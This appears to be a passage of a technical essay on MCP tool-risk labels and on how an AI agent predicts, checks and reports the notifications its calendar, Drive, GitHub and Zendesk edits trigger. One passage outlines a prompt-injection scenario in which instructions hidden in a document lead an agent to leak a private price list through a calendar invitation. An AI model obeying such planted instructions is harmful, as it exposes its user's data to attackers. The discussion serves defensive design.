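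According to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI checks a tool's labels in order. A read-only tool may run without approval, and a destructive one always needs it. An open-world tool that is neither read-only nor destructive also requires confirmation. For any other tool, Codex follows the user's configured approval policy.

MCPProxy, a program that sits between agents and MCP servers, sorts tools into read, write and destructive. Its developer says in Dumbris (2026), *Deep Dive*, that MCPProxy stores idempotentHint and openWorldHint but doesn't yet use them to route calls. It also treats an unlabelled tool as an ordinary write tool, which is more lenient than MCP's default.

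### Google's labels on its calendar tools

Google sets all four labels to false for create_event. For update_event, Google sets idempotentHint to true and the other three to false.

Most of this labeling is defensible. Creating an event adds a calendar entry and deletes nothing. The tool also works on one known service, while a web search can return a page written by anyone. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* supports this reading by letting developers set openWorldHint to false for a tool limited to a "bounded private account or workspace", even if another company hosts the service.

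Omitting the destructive label is harder to justify for update_event. Google defines a tool without that label as one that can only add things, but update_event can remove guests and attachments, replace all of an event's reminders and overwrite its description. If Lena has typed a long agenda into the description, a careless update could erase it.

The open-world label is also debatable for both tools, because a guest can have any email address. Model Context Protocol's C# software kit describes an open-world tool as one that can interact with "an unpredictable or dynamic set of entities", which fits a guest list that changes with every call. OpenAI's *Define tools* says to set the label to true when a tool can affect public or external systems. When Google emails Carlos an invitation, his employer's calendar system may add an entry, which would mean Lena's agent has affected an external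 system.

Other companies interpret the labels differently. Outreach, which makes sales software, marks all its tools as open-world in its *Tool Annotations* because they reach the company's own servers. By that standard, even blocking out an hour for lunch in Google Calendar would be open-world. Anthropic counts a tool as destructive if it modifies or deletes data, while OpenAI uses the label for tools whose results are hard or impossible to reverse.

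The table applies these definitions to Google's two tools. Only the first row gives actual labels, and the rest is interpretation.

| Whose definition | Is create_event destructive? | Is update_event destructive? | Are they open-world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's actual labels | No | No | No |
| MCP's schema | No, it only adds | Yes, it can remove and overwrite | Arguable |
| Anthropic's checklist | Probably not | Yes, it modifies data | No definition |
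| OpenAI's two guides | Yes, if its emails count | Yes, if its emails count | One suggests no, the other yes |
| Outreach's guide | Probably not | Yes, it modifies data | Yes |

OpenAI's row depends on whether an email, which Lena can't unsend, counts as a result of the call.

OpenAI checks labels when developers submit tools for its directory. It says wrong or missing labels are a common cause of rejection, and its rules list "sending" among the actions that developers must label explicitly. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection that asked for a justification of every label. The review should catch a tool that sends messages but is labeled read-only. It is less likely to catch a calendar tool that sends emails as a by-product, because a reviewer can only compare the labels with their definitions, and none of the definitions mentions notifications.

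### What a user relying on the labels would miss

Suppose Lena's agent is about to invite Amir, Beth, Carlos and Dana to a meeting. If Codex works as Vaughan describes, it applies the approval policy Lena has configured, because of how Google labeled the tool. If she has allowed ordinary edits, the four invitations go out without her confirmation. If Google had set openWorldHint to true, Codex would have shown her a confirmation dialog first.

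MCPProxy might not stop the call either. Dumbris suggests asking for confirmation only before destructive actions and letting tools that read or add things run automatically. Under Google's labels, that policy would let an agent invite two hundred people without confirmation.

The labels also stay the same whatever the agent puts in the call. Blocking out an hour for lunch and inviting two hundred guests both use create_event, so both have the same four labels. A client that relies only on these labels can either ask about every create_event call, which will annoy users who mostly block out time for themselves, or never ask, which will let the two hundred invitations go out without the user's confirmation.

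Google's server and Claude can both ask for approval, so users don't have to depend on the labels alone. But as of March 2026, no MCP client displayed the labels in its approval prompts, according to Hungerford and colleagues. Even with better labels, Lena might have had to work out from the guest list that the call would send emails.

A wrong open-world label can also weaken protection against data theft. The software developer Simon Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three may follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a document and send the private data out. Hungerford and colleagues suggest that a client could block open-world tools once an agent has read private data.

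Under Google's labels, create_event would get past that rule. An attacker could hide instructions in a document for Lena's agent to create an event, paste her price list into the description and add the attacker as a guest. By default, Google would then email the attacker an invitation, and the event would include the price list. A client can guard against this by keeping its own list of tools that can send messages instead of relying on the platform's labels.

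### Whether a repeated update emails the guests again

Google labels update_event as idempotent, which is correct for the calendar itself, because moving a meeting to 3 p.m. twice leaves it at 3 p.m. Google doesn't specify whether the guests get a second email. It might compare the new details with the old ones and send nothing if they match, or it might email everyone again, because each call requests notifications unless the agent turns them off.

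A client may treat the idempotent label as permission to repeat a call automatically. This matters more under MCP's latest revision, because a client can no longer resume a reply that breaks off and has to send the request again as a new one (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). If the connection drops after Google moves Lena's meeting but before the reply arrives, the client may repeat the call. If Google doesn't check whether the second call changes anything, her four guests could get two emails each. The agent would see only one successful reply, so it would report one update.

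A developer could settle the question by using a test account to invite a guest, move the event, repeat the identical call and count the emails. The test should also cover changing the description and adding someone who is already a guest, since Google may handle these differently.

Until someone has done this, a client that loses a reply should read the event before trying again. If the meeting is already at 3 p.m., the client doesn't need to repeat the call. This check is even more useful for create_event, which Google doesn't label as idempotent. Repeating that call could create a duplicate meeting, as in Outlook.

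### Proposals for richer labels and earlier checks

Developers propose changes to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in documents called Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs). MCP's *Tool Annotations Charter* sets up a group, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, to discuss proposals about labels. The group can make recommendations but can't change the protocol.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
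|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Labels for trust and for sensitive data | Draft |
| SEP-1984 | A broader set of labels for company policies and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-1862 | A check before each call | Draft |
| Discussion 2382 | Labels for private data, sending data out and reversibility | Suggestion under discussion in March 2026 |

The July 2026 revision of MCP made no changes to the four existing labels and added no new ones.

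SEP-1913 would let a server mark the data it returns as, for example, sensitive or private, and let clients carry those marks into later calls. A client could then ask Lena before her agent put a private price list into an invitation. kapil8811's experimental code for the proposal, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, also lets servers declare where a tool's output goes and how severe its outcomes are. Declaring a destination is close to warning about recipients, but the proposal is mainly about protecting data. An email telling thirty colleagues that a meeting has moved interrupts all of them even though it contains nothing sensitive.

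The proposed egressHint label has a similar limit. According to Dumbris, it would mark tools that can send data externally, which describes create_event well but might not cover a Jira edit that emails only colleagues. Another label proposed in the same discussion, reversibleHint, would mark tools whose effects can be undone. Google could arguably set it to true for create_event if it considered only the calendar entry, so the definition would need to specify whether emails count as effects.

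*SEP-1862*, by GitHub's Sam Morrow (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), addresses the problem that a tool's labels stay the same whatever a particular call does. Its example is manage_files, a tool that can both read and delete files. Because one set of labels has to cover everything the tool can do, the developer has to label it destructive, and users get warnings even for calls that only read files.

Under the proposal, the client would first send the tool's name and intended parameters to a new function, tools/resolve. The server would return the tool's definition with labels for that call, without running the tool. For manage_files with the action "read", it would label the call read-only and not destructive. The client could then decide whether to ask the user before making the call.

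Google's calendar server could return a closed-world label for Lena's lunch and an open-world one for her meeting with Carlos and Dana. It might also be able to change the tool's description to "This call will email four people", since the reply contains the tool's whole definition, not just its labels.

This could help even more on Jira, where an ordinary user's agent usually can't read the notification rules. Atlassian's server can read those rules, so it could work out the likely recipients and return a count of them without showing the agent the rules or names. But SamMorrowDrums wants the check to take milliseconds, and predicting what a chain of automation rules will do could take much longer.

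Clients could also skip the check if they weren't going to ask the user anyway, which makes sense if the check is only meant to avoid needless prompts. But an agent that runs without approvals most needs a warning about notifications, because nobody else will look at the recipients before the call. Its client should therefore run the check and pass the result to the agent.

One reviewer, connor4312, liked the idea but wondered whether developers would want to support it for every tool on a server. The reviewer also asked what a client should do if the returned definition requires different parameters from the ones it just sent.

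### Would a "tells other people" label pass the maintainers' tests?

People who worked on MCP doubted the value of labels from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, wondered how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

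Hungerford and colleagues describe several limits of these labels. A server can falsely label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Labels don't enforce anything, so a company that needs to be sure no data leaves its network should use network controls or isolate the agent. A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has, which a label on one tool can't show.

They propose five questions for judging new labels and describe them as tentative. Suppose someone proposes a label called notifiesOthersHint, which is true if a call may cause messages to be sent to people other than the user.

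1. **What would clients do differently?** They could warn the user that the call may send messages, or tell the agent to set the notify parameter explicitly. Another maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, raised this question about an early draft of SEP-1984, because he couldn't see how clients would act on its labels. The new label has an answer, but a weak one on platforms such as Jira, where almost any edit may notify someone. If nearly every tool had the label, users would soon ignore the warning.
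2. **Does it need trust?** A value of true is useful even from an unknown server, since the worst result is an unnecessary question. A value of false is useful only if the client trusts the server.
3. **Could an existing field do the job?** MCP lets developers add their own data to a tool in a field called _meta. A company that runs both the server and the client could use it to try out the label now. Claude or ChatGPT wouldn't know what a company's private field meant, so wider use would need a standard label.
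4. **Does it help clients reason about combinations of tools?** Yes, because a tool that messages other people may give an attacker a way to get data out. But egressHint would cover much of the same ground, so the proposal would have to explain why messages within a company matter too.
5. **Is it a hint or a guarantee?** A warning that a call may notify people is still useful if some servers get it wrong. A user who needs to be certain that nobody will get an email needs a switch on the platform or a separate permission for sending messages.

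The label would probably pass the last four tests, with some overlap on the fourth. Whether it passes the first depends on whether servers can set it for each call, as SEP-1862 would allow. If they can, the client could warn Lena about the meeting with four guests but not about her lunch. A fixed label would still help with tools such as create_event, whose names don't suggest that they send email.

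### A list of recipients in the reply

A developer can already use a tool's structured output to report whom the platform has notified. For Lena's meeting, the reply could include this:

```json
{
  "event_id": "abc123",
  "notifications": [
    {"to": "carlos@client.example", "channel": "email", "status": "queued"},
    {"to": "dana@client.example", "channel": "email", "status": "queued"}
  ],
  "list_complete": false
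}
```

The "queued" status matters because the reply may arrive before the platform sends the emails. The last field indicates that other people may also get messages, for example through an automation that hasn't run yet. Without it, an agent might take a short list as proof that nobody else heard about the meeting.

Such a list offers a good answer to the maintainers' first question, since the agent could tell Lena whom it had contacted and the client could display the names. It also helps with combinations of tools, because a client could detect that an agent had read a private file and then emailed an outside address. As with any other reply, the client would have to trust the server, since a dishonest one could leave names out.

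The list of people notified belongs in a tool result's structured data rather than in _meta. OpenAI hides _meta from the model, so an agent in ChatGPT couldn't use a list there to write its report. OpenAI also advises developers to leave unnecessary personal data out of results, so a server could return only the number of people when the user isn't allowed to see who watches a ticket.

The list records what happened and is useful only if it is accurate, so it fails as a hint in the sense of the fifth question. This is a reason to put it in the tool's reply, where the platform can fill it in from its own notification system. Zendesk already does something close to this by including an audit in its replies to ordinary updates. The MCP group is considering whether to add standard labels to replies as well as to tools, which could give clients one format across platforms.

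## One task followed through: what an agent can predict, check and report

Tool labels don't show that an edit will send messages, so agents have to rely largely on the general rules their developers give them. OpenAI's rules are broad enough to cover notifications sent by a platform, but the examples in them concern what the agent itself does or writes.

### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current edition of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI now organises the document around five values, including care and minimising harm. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Care includes attending to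 the circumstances of the people affected.

The Model Spec also has a section on side effects. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gave sending emails, modifying external documents and expanding permissions as examples. It told models to prefer approaches that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible, and to document what they did. The list doesn't include notifications, though the email Google sends when an agent shares a file is arguably a further side effect of expanding permissions. The section's two worked examples were about clearing out an inbox and putting a Social Security number in a web address. Elsewhere in that edition, OpenAI told models never to message someone on their own initiative to settle a user's conflict with that person, but this rule is also about messages the agent writes.

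The current rules apply only to what is "foreseeable". An agent can foresee the emails that Google's calendar tools send by default, but it can only warn the user that rules it can't see may send others.

The new edition also made the section on side effects a "user-level principle", according to a changelog entry quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A user can explicitly override a principle at that level, but the section used to be a root-level rule, which nobody could override. Mowshowitz regretted the change but passed on an assessment from Anthropic's Opus model that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Lena can now tell her agent not to worry about side effects, even if Carlos, who gets the emails, objects.

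Under a related rule, which is still root-level, a model must treat its side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even if the task looks like a test. An agent in what seems to be a practice workspace should therefore assume its invitations reach real people.

Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, describes new guidance on context in OpenAI's Model Spec that is also relevant to notifications. Information that suits a private reply to the user may be inappropriate in an email or a shared document. When an action is costly or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the bank details have changed. An unfamiliar outside address on a guest list seems like a similar reason to check. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model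 Spec.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the company's aims for its Claude models. According to *Avoiding harm*, an unofficial web version of one chapter, Claude's uninstructed behaviour generally has to meet a higher standard than behaviour someone has asked for. Notifications can be instructed or uninstructed. If Lena asks her agent to move a meeting, telling the guests is part of the job. If she only asks it to correct a typo, she hasn't asked for Google to email thirty guests, so the agent needs a better reason to let those emails go out.

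The same chapter treats direct harm as generally worse than harm caused through a third party's free actions. A notification rule makes no free choices, so an agent can't excuse an unwanted email by saying the platform sent it.

### What approval prompts cover

Assistants' approval prompts usually cover the edits that cause notifications, because they cover most edits. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* says its Work agent stops before any action that creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes something, and gives calendar events and GitHub issues as examples. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an invitation, editing a record and changing sharing settings among the actions that may need review.

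These categories describe what the agent does, not who will be notified. If editing a ticket triggers an email to a customer, the user may see only a request to edit a record. A prompt can show much more when the agent has written the email itself. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter could open the exact message before clicking Allow. The agent normally can't show a platform's notification in advance, because the platform writes it after the edit.

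Some prompts also depend on where the agent runs. Glean's *Human-in-the-loop experience for tools* describes confirmation prompts for actions that change data, including Jira updates and pull requests. These prompts appear only in interactive sessions of Glean's web app, and the person who builds a workflow can exempt particular steps.

Asking the user for confirmation is less reliable when an agent runs all the time, since the user may not be there to answer. Users of dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, define in advance what the agent may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). These instructions could cover notifications, such as "tell guests when a meeting moves, but ask me before you share a file outside the company."

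### Four edits on a Tuesday morning

The following task is invented, but the platforms behave as their documentation describes. Lena tells her agent, "Move Thursday's client review from 2 to 3 p.m., share the revised brief with Beth, Carlos and Elif, open a pull request with the invoice fix, and give the rounding-error ticket to Farah."

The review is in Google Calendar and has four guests: Lena's colleagues Amir and Beth, and Carlos and Dana from the client. The brief is in Google Drive, and Elif is another of Lena's colleagues. The pull request changes files that belong to the billing team, whose five members are Amir, Beth, Farah, Goran and Hana. Two people watch the repository. A customer opened the ticket in Zendesk, and it is assigned to Lena. Lena isn't an administrator of any of these services, and her agent can't read her email.

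Before it changes anything, the agent reads the event, the code owners file, the billing team's membership and the number of watchers. It then lists the people it expects each edit to notify and chooses the settings.

| Edit | Settings | Expected recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Move the review | notificationLevel: ALL | Amir, Beth, Carlos, Dana |
| Share the brief | sendNotificationEmail: true for Beth and Elif, and a question to Lena about Carlos | Beth, Elif, perhaps Carlos |
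| Open the pull request | No notify parameter. Not a draft, and no mentions in the text | Amir, Beth, Farah, Goran, Hana |
| Reassign the ticket | No notify parameter. An internal note for Farah, with public: false | Farah |

This comes to 13 notifications if Carlos gets an email about the brief. They would go to only eight people, because Beth is on three of the lists and Amir, Carlos and Farah are each on two.

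The agent sets each parameter, even when the default would do the same thing, so that its record of the calls shows what it requested.

### One question about the outsiders

The agent can open the pull request straight away, because Lena asked for it and the repository is open only to her colleagues. The other edits may reach people outside the company, so the agent puts them all in one message to Lena:

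"Moving the review will notify Carlos and Dana at the client. Should Google also email Carlos the brief, or would you rather send it to him yourself? I don't expect the customer to hear about the new assignee, but your company may have a Zendesk rule that I can't see."

Lena replies that the client should know about the new time, that the ticket can go ahead, and that she will send Carlos the brief herself with a note about the prices. The agent gives Carlos access with sendNotificationEmail set to false. That leaves 12 expected notifications, still to eight people.

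If Lena had given the task at night and gone to bed, the agent could have opened the pull request, shared the brief with Beth and Elif, and left the rest for the morning. But if the meeting were at eight the next morning, waiting could be worse for the client than an unapproved email. Lena can avoid this dilemma by telling the agent in advance that it may always notify guests when it moves a meeting.

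### Looking for traces

The agent finds its best evidence in Zendesk. Zendesk's response to the update includes the ticket's audit, which the connector passes to the agent. The audit lists the email to Farah that the agent expected. It also lists an email the agent had not predicted, which a trigger called "Tell support lead about reassignments" sent to Noor, who runs the support team. The audit lists no email to the customer.

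The pull request's timeline shows that GitHub has asked the billing team for a review, but not whether any of the team's five members got a notification. An hour later, the agent checks again and finds a review by Amir, so Amir knows about the pull request.

Google provides less information. The brief's list of permissions shows only that Beth, Carlos and Elif can open it. The event shows the new time and lists all four guests as having accepted, but they had already accepted the 2 p.m. meeting, so the agent can't treat this as proof that they know about the move to 3 p.m.

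Google Calendar's audit log could settle this, but it is only open to administrators. The agent doesn't ask for access to it.

### The finished report

The agent sorts people by the best evidence it has for each. It counts someone as confirmed if a platform's record includes a notification to them, or if they have since done something that shows they know about the edit. It lists each person once, even if they were due several notifications.

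| Status | People | Evidence | Not yet confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 3: Amir, Farah, Noor | Amir reviewed the pull request. Zendesk recorded emails to Farah and Noor about the ticket | Whether Amir knows the new meeting time, and whether Farah has heard about the pull request |
| Expected but unconfirmed | 6: Beth, Carlos, Dana, Elif, Goran, Hana | The agent requested notifications about the meeting and the brief. GitHub asked the billing team for a review | Whether any of the six has seen a notification |
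| Unknown | Up to 2 repository watchers, and anyone a hidden rule adds | GitHub shows two watchers | Who they are, whether they follow pull requests, and whether they are already in the rows above |

Below the table, the agent adds: "Carlos can open the brief, but I asked Google not to email him, so he will need a message from you. Noor was not on my list. If it matters that Carlos and Dana know about 3 p.m., please check with them before Thursday."

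The last column shows a problem that the single count would hide. Amir's review doesn't mention the meeting, so if a report listed him only as "confirmed", Lena could think he knew about the new time.

The two watchers are Beth, who is already in the table, and Kim, who follows all activity in the repository. So the edits notified ten people, if everyone has notifications switched on. The agent predicted eight of them, found Noor in the audit, and allowed for Kim without being able to name her. It can accurately report that it notified "nine people that I know of, and possibly some watchers", but not that it notified only the eight it predicted.

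The result depends heavily on the platforms. If the ticket had been in Jira, the agent would have had no record of the emails. Farah would have moved to the second row unless she had done something on the ticket, and the agent would probably never have learned about Noor. If the review had been in Outlook, the agent could not have chosen a notification setting, and Lena would only have had to decide whether to move the meeting.

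### Extra calls and extra permissions

Apart from writing the code, the task needs six calls that change something: one each for the meeting, the pull request and the ticket, and three for the brief. The procedure adds four calls before these and at least two after, which at least doubles the total. Reading more can be expensive, and in the ServiceNow experiment by Gupta and colleagues, adding an audit log nearly tripled GPT-5.1's cost per task.

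The agent doesn't need to make these checks every time. Blocking out an hour for lunch notifies no guests, so there is nothing to look up. The checks are most useful when an edit reaches outsiders or a group address, or affects many tickets. Checking GitHub a second time is also optional. Without that check, Amir would have stayed in the second row, and the report would still have been accurate.

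Permissions are a more serious concern than calls, since access to Lena's mailbox or the company's audit logs would expose far more than the task needs. OpenAI advised in 2025 that the agreed limits of an agent's task should keep its access as small as possible. It is usually better for an assistant to report that it couldn't confirm whether Goran got an email than to be given administrator rights to find out, and Lena can ask Goran when the answer matters.

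### Questions that users stop reading

If an agent asks about every recipient, its user will soon click Approve out of habit. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands they approve are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

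A test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports on its blog that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, and infers that people read plans carefully and click through individual prompts. Another possible explanation is that plans contain more choices a user might reasonably dislike. Still, the difference between plans and prompts favours the way Lena's agent asked. It sent one message about three edits, named the outsiders, and gave her a real choice. Six separate prompts would have contained the same information, but Lena might not have read the one about Carlos.

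An agent that asks fewer questions also finishes more work. In the tests of unauthorised changes described earlier, GPT-5.4 completed fewer tasks when the researchers told it to stop and ask, but it also no longer made unauthorised changes that outsiders could see.

Standing instructions can further reduce how often the agent needs to ask, but the agent shouldn't invent them. Cornelißen notes that, under the new Model Spec, a model shouldn't store a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. Lena wanted to send this brief to Carlos herself, but she may want Google to email him another time.

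An automated check like Anthropic's wouldn't remove the need to ask, because a classifier that receives only the tool call can't detect a trigger that emails Noor.

### When silence does the harm

To avoid disturbing people, an agent might set notificationLevel to NONE when it moves the review. Carlos and Dana, who use another calendar system, would then join the call an hour early and wait for Lena. They would have had no way to prevent this, and it is much worse than getting an email they didn't need.

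The agent should therefore ask what each person has to do differently because of the edit. Carlos and Dana have to turn up at another time and Farah has to take over a ticket, so they need to know. If the agent had only corrected a typo in the meeting's description, no guest would have had to do anything, and NONE would have been a sensible choice for the two who use Google Calendar. But NONE could still have left Carlos's and Dana's copies slightly out of date.

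When the agent suppresses a message, it should name the person who didn't get it. Lena plans to send Carlos the brief, but if she forgets, he will come to the review without having read it, because he doesn't know he can open it and so can't ask for it.
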